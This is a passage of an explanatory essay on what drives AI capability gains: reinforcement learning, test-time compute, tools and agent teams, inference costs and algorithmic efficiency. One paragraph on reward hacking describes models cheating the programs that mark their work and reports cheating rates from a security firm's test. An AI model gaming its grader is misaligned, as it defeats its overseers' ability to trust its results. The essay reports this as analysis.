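In RL, a model learns little from problems it already solves nearly every time. If a model with 99 per cent accuracy attempts each problem 16 times, it succeeds every time on 85 per cent of problems, and those attempts contribute nothing to training. Khatri's team permanently dropped any problem once the model's pass rate reached 90 per cent, and this raised the ceiling on performance. RL therefore needs a constant supply of harder tasks as models improve.

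Much of that supply comes from people. Dwarkesh Patel describes an industry, earning billions of dollars a year, in which experts write example solutions and marking schemes for one skill after another, including skills as narrow as converting old documents into polished Word files. He thinks each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. In February 2026 a manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind and Meta, said that RL made up more than half of the company's training work, up from less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Scale AI sells this service, so it has an interest in the trend, but the developers also report a shift toward RL.

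A task also has to be repeatable. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel argues that this is why models have improved more slowly at using ordinary websites than at coding, even though a program can easily check whether an order went through. A developer can make a thousand identical copies of a software project and let a thousand agents work on them at once, but can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout. Someone has to build a copy of the site first, which still takes a lot of labour. If AI learns to build these copies well, the shortage of them could ease quickly, since models are best at writing software.

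Poor marking also limits RL. If a model can fool the program that marks its answers, RL rewards it for doing so, which researchers call reward hacking. More compute then makes the model better at cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports a test by the security company Gray Swan with 25 scenarios that gave models a chance to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1 per cent of the time, while several other developers' models cheated more than 10 per cent of the time. The spread suggests that developers can largely control the problem on tasks like these. It will probably be harder to control on longer tasks, where marking mistakes are harder to notice.

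### Work that is hard to score

Most paid work has no answer key. According to Patel, the laboratories are betting that models trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of different settings will pick up general skills, such as recovering from errors and making progress on a vague assignment for weeks. These skills would carry over to work that no program can mark.

Small experiments give mixed support for the idea that training in one subject improves a model in others. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them on other subjects. Both improved at mathematics, but their results in other subjects were mixed, and on many tests one model improved while the other got worse. Adding code to Qwen3's training improved its coding but not all of its other scores. Scale AI's Chetan Rane told Kantrowitz that "some amount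 of generalization happens" but that there are fundamental limitations. He expects models from different companies to diverge as each company trains for its own market.

Microsoft's training of MAI-Thinking-1 also suggests that skills do not readily transfer from one area to another. The company trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined them into a single model. It would have had less reason to do this if training in any one of these areas had been enough for the others.

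However, Cheng's models had 12 to 14 billion parameters and trained for a few hundred steps on one or two subjects. The laboratories are relying on much larger models and a far wider range of tasks, and that variety may make skills more general. Kinniment and colleagues found that the laboratories' latest models seem to be improving on work that is hard to score, though better pretraining could also explain this.

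The range of tasks that can be scored is also growing. An expert can list 30 specific things a good legal memo needs, and another model can check each one. This makes a matter of judgement almost checkable, but only to the extent that the list captures what makes a memo good, and a heavily trained model will exploit whatever the list misses. The method works least well for choosing a research question or running a company, where the result may take years to appear and nobody can repeat the attempt 16 times.

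## What do longer thinking, tools and teams of agents add?

A trained model can do much more when it has more computation for each answer or better software, even though its weights (the numbers fixed in training) stay the same. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised leading models' token budget twentyfold, it found that they could complete hacking tasks about seven times as long. Such gains are largest where a model can test its own work. Unlike training, the extra computation costs money every time someone uses the model.

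### Ways to spend computation on an answer

The simplest way to apply more compute to a problem is to let the model produce a longer chain of reasoning, which reinforcement learning has trained models to use well. A model can try an approach, find a contradiction and start again.

Another is to make many separate attempts. If one attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that 20 attempts contain a success is

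1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88

But about 18 of the user's 20 answers are wrong, so picking one at random still succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. Someone or something has to find a correct one. If the answers are computer programs, running tests may be enough to do this.

Without a test to check its answers, the model can return the most common one. In 20 attempts, two matching correct answers can be enough if the 18 wrong ones are all different. But if one wrong answer is more common than the correct one, the model returns the wrong answer, and more attempts only make that more certain.

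A checker that makes mistakes also limits the gain from repeated attempts. Suppose one attempt in ten is right, and the checker accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 20 attempts, it will accept on average 1.8 right answers and 1.8 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about half the time. That is five times the success rate of a single attempt, but making 2,000 attempts would not raise it further. Real attempts also aren't fully independent, because they come from the same model and share its weaknesses.

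Search uses the checker earlier. The model proposes several next steps, the checker scores them, and the model continues only from the promising ones. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, Noam Brown of OpenAI said in 2024 that letting a poker program think about a hand for 20 seconds improved its play as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. But a poker program can calculate where each move might lead because the game has fixed rules, which most work doesn't have.

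Finally, several agents can work at the same time, either on the same task or on different parts of it.

### From Snell's experiments to o3

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these methods on 500 questions from high-school mathematics competitions. The researchers used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. Ordinary models of the time were bad at correcting themselves, so they trained one version to revise its answers and another to score each step of a solution.

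The best method depended on how hard the question was. On easier questions, the first attempt was usually on the right track, and revising it tended to work better than starting again. Harder questions could require trying several approaches. The usual method is to generate many answers and keep the one the checker scores highest. By choosing a method to suit each question, the researchers matched that method's results with about a quarter of the computation, not counting the computation used to estimate each question's difficulty.

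They also compared the model with one about 14 times larger, giving both the same total compute for training and use. The smaller model with more thinking time often won on easy and intermediate questions. On the hardest ones, extra thinking helped very little, and a larger model was a better use of the compute. Heavier use also favored the larger model on hard questions, because the smaller one needed compute for its extra thinking each time.

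OpenAI turned longer thinking into a product that September with o1. The preview version cost six times as much per token as GPT-4o and wrote many more tokens. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord pointed out that plain repeated sampling produces a chart much like the one OpenAI published for o1's thinking time. He guessed that o1 did better than repeated sampling, but the chart was not enough to show it.

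Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), estimated how much of the improvement in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from longer reasoning. He compared its scores at different lengths of reasoning with those of Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base. He drew a line through the newer model's scores and measured how far the older model fell below it at the same length. He credited that gap to RL and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

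| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier used the same pair of models and put the share at about half. They compared the older model with the newer one, whose thinking mode was turned off. Even then, the newer model wrote about twice as much reasoning as the older one, so some of the gain that looked like the result of better training came from longer reasoning. Ord's correction is sound, but it covers one pair of models, and the 92 per cent figure depends on drawing a straight line close to a score of zero.

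By early 2025, this kind of thinking was affordable for single questions. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Long tasks cost far more. Ord estimates that o3 cost about $350 per hour of human work on the longest software tasks it could complete half the time.

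### Where do larger budgets stop helping?

For agents, the broadest measurements come from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which covers hacking, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. AISI gave each model a large token budget and recorded how its score changed as it used more tokens. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent on two sets of software tasks. Models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve around 8 per cent of AISI's shorter hacking tasks. No model completed one longer exercise, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

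In earlier tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on hacking tasks. If a doubling adds 3 points, a gain of 30 points takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times as many tokens.

That smooth rise is made up of abrupt changes on individual tasks. According to *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies fairly little between runs. With fewer tokens the model almost always fails, and with more it usually succeeds. The benchmark's score climbs steadily because different tasks have different thresholds. Separate short attempts therefore can't replace one long attempt. Ten runs of 1 million tokens may all stop before the point where a single run of 10 million would have succeeded. The paper also found that new models solve new tasks, and that it is hard to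 predict which ones from older models' results.

Newer models make better use of large token budgets. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking task that leading models completed 80 per cent of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Across models released over the previous year, that length also grew about 60 per cent faster at the higher limit. This fits the suggestion by METR's researchers that progress stayed steady during OpenAI's pretraining pause because models were getting better at using extra tokens. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task set.

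On some tests, extra computation stops improving results. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual computation budget. AISI suggests that more computation helps most where an agent can check its work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

Accuracy can also stay flat as the token budget grows because the model does not use the extra tokens. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions that require combining several facts. Its accuracy was 55.1 per cent with a requested budget of 1,000 tokens and 54.7 per cent with 10,000. But with the larger budget it wrote about 1,270 tokens by its own count, which is only a rough guide.

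### Tools, memory and the harness

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to act. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) uses the term "agent harness" for programs such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which break a large project into tasks that a model can handle. When the model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. For example, the model might write a program, read an error message and fix the line that caused it. Longer thinking alone doesn't give the model this outside evidence about its mistakes.

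A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. A larger window lets the model read more of a project at once, but long jobs still exceed it. Harnesses therefore save notes, retrieve relevant documents or replace old material with a summary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a simple version in which the model summarises the earlier text once it passes 130,000 tokens, then continues from the summary. A run can therefore use 5 to 30 million tokens in total even if the window holds only 200,000. However, the summary may omit a detail that later turns out to matter.

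The best-known attempt to compare such additions is Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the training compute that a model without the addition would need to perform as well. If a model with a calculator does as well on arithmetic as a model without one that was trained with five times the compute, the calculator has a gain of 5.

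| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates | unchanged |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | over 13 on a question-answering test | unchanged |
| Retrieving similar text from a store | over 43 on one text-prediction test, less on others | under 1.1 times |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
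| An agent that divides up work and learns from its errors (LATS) | over 10 on a coding test | about 80 times |
| A checker that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |

Tools add the most capability for the compute they use, because they add almost none to each answer. A calculator, for example, instantly does arithmetic that a language model does slowly and badly. Toolformer and WebGPT needed extra training, but it took only about 0.1 and 0.01 per cent of the original training compute, respectively.

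Davidson's team drew their estimates from other papers and ran no experiments. They usually looked for a small model with the addition that beat a larger one without it, and took the difference in training compute as the minimum gain. This minimum can be too high. Toolformer's figure, for example, comes from beating GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on far less text than the Chinchilla scaling law recommends. A better-trained model could have matched GPT-3 with less compute, so the true gain may be below 20. Each estimate also applies only to particular tests, since a tool such as a calculator helps with arithmetic but not with writing an essay. Multiplying the gains together could overstate their combined effect, because two additions may fix the same mistakes.

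A later estimate is broadly consistent with these figures. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, finds that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much computation per answer to perform as well. At that rate, the checker's 200-fold increase should be equivalent to about 44 times the training compute, and Davidson's team found at least 26. But MIRI also found that scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period it examined. Models with more training reached higher scores at any number of tokens, so the best results still need both more training and longer thinking.

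All of Davidson's comparisons are at least three years old, and similar tests of recent models are scarce. Some evidence comes from accidents. Second Thoughts reports that Anthropic's attempts to free up computing capacity made Claude Code noticeably worse at least three times. Today's leading models have also trained with tools from the start, so removing the tools would not show what a model designed to work without them could do.

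### Are several agents better than one?

OpenAI's researchers increasingly run several agents at once. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four at a time, and over a tenth ran at least 16, iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Many of these agents may be doing unrelated jobs, so the figures don't show whether agents work better in teams. On a single job, one agent often outperforms several with the same budget.

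In the Gemini test, a single agent beat a chain of agents by 55.1 to 50.7 per cent with a budget of 1,000 tokens. With 100 tokens, the chain won by 46.2 to 33.3 per cent, but it wrote nearly four times as many visible words, so the budgets were not equal in practice. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) matched requested budgets rather than reported token counts because it found the reported counts unreliable.

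Smaller models show the same pattern on a practical task. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) split the work between a planner and a second stage that carried out the plan, which lowered the success rate. Generating several plans and choosing among them recovered part of the loss, but a single agent was still more accurate and used far fewer tokens. Agents can lose information or misread an instruction at each handover.

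Whether a team of agents helps can depend on the model. *WybeCoder* (2026) had models write programs along with proofs that they were correct. Dividing the proof among agents helped Gemini 3 significantly, but GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models did better with a single agent. The researchers suspect that post-training affects how a model should divide its budget.

One of the clearer advantages of parallel work is that it saves time, since 16 agents can run simultaneously while a single chain of reasoning has to proceed token by token. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that voting among parallel attempts could reach the same accuracy on mathematics 1.6 times faster than longer reasoning, although it used more tokens.

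Working in parallel can also keep improving results after longer reasoning stops helping. On the programming contest problems in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), revising one solution scored higher than parallel attempts at every token budget (about 0.49 versus 0.45 at 160,000 tokens), but the gains from revision then levelled off. Running 16 threads, each with 16 rounds of checking and revision, raised the score past that plateau and used up to 7.6 million tokens per problem.

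How the system combines the attempts matters too. For long tasks, a vote on the final answer throws away most of what the agents learned. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) instead had another agent use tools to search the full records of all the attempts and then write a combined answer. This beat the other methods on six benchmarks with three models.

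### The cost of every answer

If each further gain takes ten times as many tokens per answer, the most capable AI could soon cost more than the people it is meant to replace. Ord argued this in detail in December 2025.

METR usually gives agents a generous budget when it measures their time horizons. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* divides the cost of a task as long as an agent's time horizon by the hours a person would need to do it. At their cheapest, the agents ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer in METR's data. The rate rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of an agent's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The two-hour tasks were less than three times as long but cost about 25 times as much, roughly $240 each instead of $10, and GPT-5 still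 failed them half the time.

Agents with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that METR's trend might be turning into a record of what is possible at any price, which he called the "Formula 1 of AI performance". He called his evidence moderate. It covered few models, and METR had only estimated the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models, so those models' true costs could have been several times lower.

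One reply is that longer tasks should cost more, since a person also charges eight times as much for eight hours as for one. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for tracking an agent's cost as a fraction of a person's. If a new model completes tasks twice as long for twice the money, that fraction stays the same, and the gain can be repeated without AI becoming uneconomic. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but it illustrated the idea with invented data.

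In AISI's hacking results, going from tasks that take a human 2 hours to tasks that take 14 required 20 times the tokens, so tokens per hour of human work rose about threefold. Longer tasks account for most of the increase, and the rising hourly cost that worries Ord accounts for the rest. This rise is much gentler than GPT-5's, although the tasks and the required success rate were different. AISI's rule of thumb is less encouraging, because it puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, a one-hour task at millions and a week's work at billions, so token use grows faster than human time.

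Some users already find large bills for agents worth paying. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, and the tenth who used them most each used at least $23,000 worth. To keep the agents for three months, the median staff member said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power. But OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, and few employers have researchers whose time is worth as much.

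### Falling prices and distillation

Ord looked at each model's price when it was new. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that the price of any given ability then falls, very roughly by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost was still about a third of o4-mini's.

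One cause is distillation. A developer has an expensive model reason at length about many problems, keeps the good solutions and trains a smaller model to imitate them. Suppose the large model solves a million problems at $10 each, for a total of $10 million. If the small model can then do similar work for 10 cents a problem, the savings cover that expense after about a million uses. Distillation thus replaces much of the recurring cost of answers with a one-time training cost. Davidson's team estimated that learning from a larger model's explanations improved results on a range of tests about as much as using ten times the training compute would, for 2.5 per cent of the original training cost.

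Distilled models tend to be more brittle and do especially well on benchmarks, so benchmark prices may exaggerate the saving. Epoch AI also expects models below some size to be too small for general work as agents. Distillation also requires somebody to pay for the expensive model first.

In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) later measured an even faster fall. He tracked the lowest cost, counting all tokens used, of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A GPQA Diamond score that cost $0.30 a question in early 2025 could be reached for $0.0004 a question with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, prices fell by 66 per cent a quarter (about 75-fold a year) just after a model first reached a score, but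 by only 32 per cent a quarter (about 5-fold a year) two years later.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, the price of a token fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu's estimate is sensitive to the choice of tests, and leaving out those that models may have seen in training moved it by 0.49 log points a year.

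Roodman and Zhu can both be right, because Roodman assumes that buyers always switch to the cheapest model that is good enough. Real customers often don't, and they may prefer a better answer to a cheaper one. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on a broad index of tests and cost $3.69 per task, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 for about a third of the price.

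We can use these figures to estimate how fast prices must fall to answer Ord. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon grows about tenfold a year. If the number of tokens grows with task length as it did in AISI's hacking tests, a task ten times as long takes about 35 times the tokens. The hourly cost of the longest tasks then falls only if the price of a given task drops by more than a factor of 3.5 a year. Epoch AI's estimates of the price decline are all faster than that, and Zhu's are slower. Epoch AI's fit this calculation better because they hold performance fixed and count every token. But they come from short questions with definite answers, and nobody has published a comparable price series for tasks that take a person days.

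## How much progress comes from better algorithms and data instead of more computing power?

Better algorithms and data have recently contributed about as much to AI progress as extra training compute has, though estimates vary widely. According to the most useful estimates for the best models, the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three to six each year. But the two sources are hard to separate, because some new methods help only in very large training runs and developers need a lot of compute to find new methods.

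### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that gives the same capability for less training compute. If a new method halves the compute needed, a developer can build the same model for half as much. Or it can use as much compute as before and get a model that would previously have taken twice as much. Researchers combine the two sources of progress in a quantity called effective compute:

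effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency since a chosen date

Suppose that in one year a developer uses four times as much training compute and its methods become six times as efficient. Its effective compute grows 4 × 6 = 24-fold. Because the two factors multiply, we need logarithms to divide the credit between them:

share from efficiency = ln(6) / ln(24) = 0.56

Efficiency therefore accounts for about 56 per cent of the growth in effective compute. Figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* imply a smaller share, between 30 and 53 per cent. The report gives a fivefold annual increase in compute for the largest training runs and a two- to sixfold gain in efficiency, which together increase effective compute 10- to 30-fold a year.

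Increasing effective compute still brings diminishing returns, as the scaling laws describe. Better methods only let a developer increase it faster than spending on compute alone would allow.

### From threefold to sixtyfold a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), produced the standard estimate for pretraining. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded each one's size, training data, release date and loss on standard texts. Then they fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which every parameter and every token counts for more as the years pass:

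effective parameters = N × e^(at)  
effective data = D × e^(bt)

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is the time in years since a reference date. If a newer model has a lower loss than an older one with the same N and D, the difference is attributed to algorithms through a and b. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. The 90 per cent interval is 2 to 22 months, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year.

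Between 2014 and 2023 this adds up to a 22,000-fold gain, while the compute in large training runs grew about a millionfold, so compute contributed more. But Ho and Besiroglu's team warned that they had not directly observed a gain that large in their data. Developers were also increasing compute while methods improved, so a statistical fit can easily confuse the two.

The *Rosetta Stone* paper, which introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, tried to avoid this confusion. Ho and colleagues first measured the effect of compute alone, using three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the models differ in training compute but share a training recipe. The formula is

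capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The annual gain in efficiency is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. At a fixed amount of compute, better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year. The whole trend was 0.55 units a year, so algorithms account for slightly more than half of it.

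The estimate depends heavily on k, however, because if extra compute helps only a little, algorithms must explain more of the progress. Using the Llama 2 models gives a gain of about fourfold a year, compared with about twentyfold for the Llama 3.1 models. The full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. The central estimate is higher than the one from 2024 partly because it covers newer models and is based on benchmark results instead of loss, so it includes gains from post-training.

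MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reproduce an existing AI ability falls. For each level of ability, it tracks the least compute any model had needed so far, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average across levels was 60-fold. For the following year, the author expected a 20-fold decline, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

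One objection is that a few inefficient models can produce much of this decline. Suppose the first model to reach some score used ten times as much compute as the methods of the time required. If methods improve sixfold over the next year, the most efficient model with that score will use a sixtieth of the compute. Distillation inflates the rate further, because a small model can learn from a large one whose training compute isn't counted. The *Rosetta Stone* paper left out distilled models for this reason.

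*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI regulation, cites a range of 3- to 60-fold as if all the estimates measured the same thing. The paper addresses the risk that people could train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters of chips, and for that purpose the catch-up rate is the relevant one. Multiplying that rate by the growth in compute at the leading laboratories would be a mistake, because the rate comes mostly from models far behind the best. The estimates of threefold and sixfold are better guides to what improves the best models.

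### Where the gains come from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They removed the inventions one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. They took a few other figures from earlier research.

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
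|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | about 350 times at the scale of 2023 (extrapolated) |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7 times at the scale of 2023 |
| Mixture of experts | about 2 times |
| Better optimiser | under 2 times |
| Better normalisation (keeping numbers inside the network in a stable range) | under 2 times |
| Better tokenizer | about 1.7 times, very uncertain |
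| Better choice of training data | up to 3 times, very uncertain |

An LSTM is an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, processes all the tokens of a training text at once, and nearly all leading language models today use some form of it. A mixture of experts activates only part of the network for each token. The optimiser is the rule for adjusting the model's numbers after each batch of text.

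The individual gains don't simply multiply, just as they don't for tools and other additions to a finished model. Based on multiplying the results of the separate tests, the modern transformer should have been 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient.

The transformer's 7.9-fold advantage is for very small models. When Gundlach's team set a lower target loss, which takes more compute to reach, the advantage grew to 29-fold. By extending this trend to the much larger training runs of 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. Just two changes, the transformer and Chinchilla's balance, made up 88 per cent of that gain on a log scale. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest transformer had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. But it would explain why the inventions they tested gave less than a tenfold gain at small scale.

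If it is right, much of the measured progress did not require new ideas. Imagine a company that switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only built larger ones. Its methods would seem to become more efficient every year compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, even though the company had not improved them since 2018.

This weakens estimates that cover a decade more than those that cover a year. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) shows why with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gain appears to be about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company trains another model with 2026 methods but only 10²⁵ FLOP. If 2025 methods would have needed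 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, the gain is 2.5-fold. The correction is modest because compute grew only threefold. Davidson wants companies to publish both figures, which would settle how much scale matters.

Data may be a larger source of gains than the table suggests. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides this 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from better use of the chips and 8-fold from better data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat learns from carefully selected educational text. The breakdown is a guess, but the total without hardware is firmer, at 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold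 a year. That is slower than the standard estimate, as expected at such a small scale if Gundlach and colleagues are right.

Developers also pay experts to write training examples and use models to generate more, which are known as synthetic data. They can discard bad examples, such as solutions that fail a test, before training on the rest. Distillation, in which a stronger model generates the synthetic examples, helps small models most. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms reduce the cost of running an open model with a given science score 3.2-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* attributes most of the fall in running costs to small models learning from ever better large ones. That is a different process from the one behind the threefold gain in pretraining, so the similar figure may not be independent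 confirmation of that gain.

### Compute multipliers

People at AI laboratories call an efficiency gain a compute multiplier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained in 2025 that a multiplier of 2 lets a developer reach 40 per cent on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million. He wrote that companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10. He guessed that the combined gain had reached about fourfold a year.

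*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* disputes this. A fourfold gain every year for seven years would compound to about 16,000-fold, but the author, who admits to having no experience of training language models, finds less than a tenfold gain in core learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla's correction. The author suspects double counting. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40 per cent. Engineers then bring it back to 60. If the company records this as a 1.5-fold gain and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it has counted the same gain twice.

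Double counting is a real danger, but 16,000 is an unfair figure to argue against, because Amodei put the rate at 1.68-fold a year in 2020 and said it had probably risen a lot since. If it rose steadily to fourfold by 2025, the total over those five years is about 120-fold. That is still well above the essay's figure for learning algorithms, but Amodei may also have been including better data and longer context windows, which the essay counts separately.

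Many small improvements can add up to a large gain. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain. The average improvement was only about 4 per cent. Some of the gain came from using the chips better, which saves time without reducing the number of operations, and one improvement of 9 per cent came from installing a newer version of a standard program. Gains from better chip use are limited, because no chip can run faster than its maximum speed.

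### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, a former head of research at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between compute and performance has become unreliable. Her evidence includes small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi with 180 billion.

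Comparing parameters exaggerates this difference, because Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon was trained on only 3.5 trillion. Training compute is roughly six times the parameters times the tokens, which gives 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters as Llama but used only about five times as much compute. At the sixfold annual rate, a gap of that size is close to a year's progress, although the two models came out only seven months apart.

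*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and separates the effects of compute, release date and developer. Among the major developers, the minimum compute needed to reach a fixed, low score fell 50-fold, so Hooker is right that small models keep overtaking older large ones. But among models from the same developer and period, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, which would raise a score of 50 per cent to 69 per cent. Comparing Llama with Falcon can't show whether scale has stopped helping, because the smaller model was also newer.

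Mertens and colleagues go further and conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. That estimate is probably too high. In their data, frontier compute grew about 5,000-fold, whereas growth of fivefold a year would give about 50-fold over the same period. Their best model for the first year is a Llama with 70 billion parameters, although the much stronger GPT-4 was already out. Starting from a weaker model trained with less compute makes the later growth in compute look larger. Their data also end in March 2025, and their formula for compute leaves out reinforcement learning.

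Their estimate of the progress that developers shared is less affected by this problem because it comes from the whole sample. It is 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year, close to the other estimates for that period. They also found that efficiency varies greatly, both between developers and among models from the same developer. After allowing for release date, a developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got about 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in ability.

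Anthropic recently put four Claude models through post-training together. The two largest were Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which has the larger base model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives their scores on Anthropic's index as 177.4 for Opus and 179.4 for Fable. Size still helped, but by only two points, less than the gain from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.1 in August.

### What the companies report

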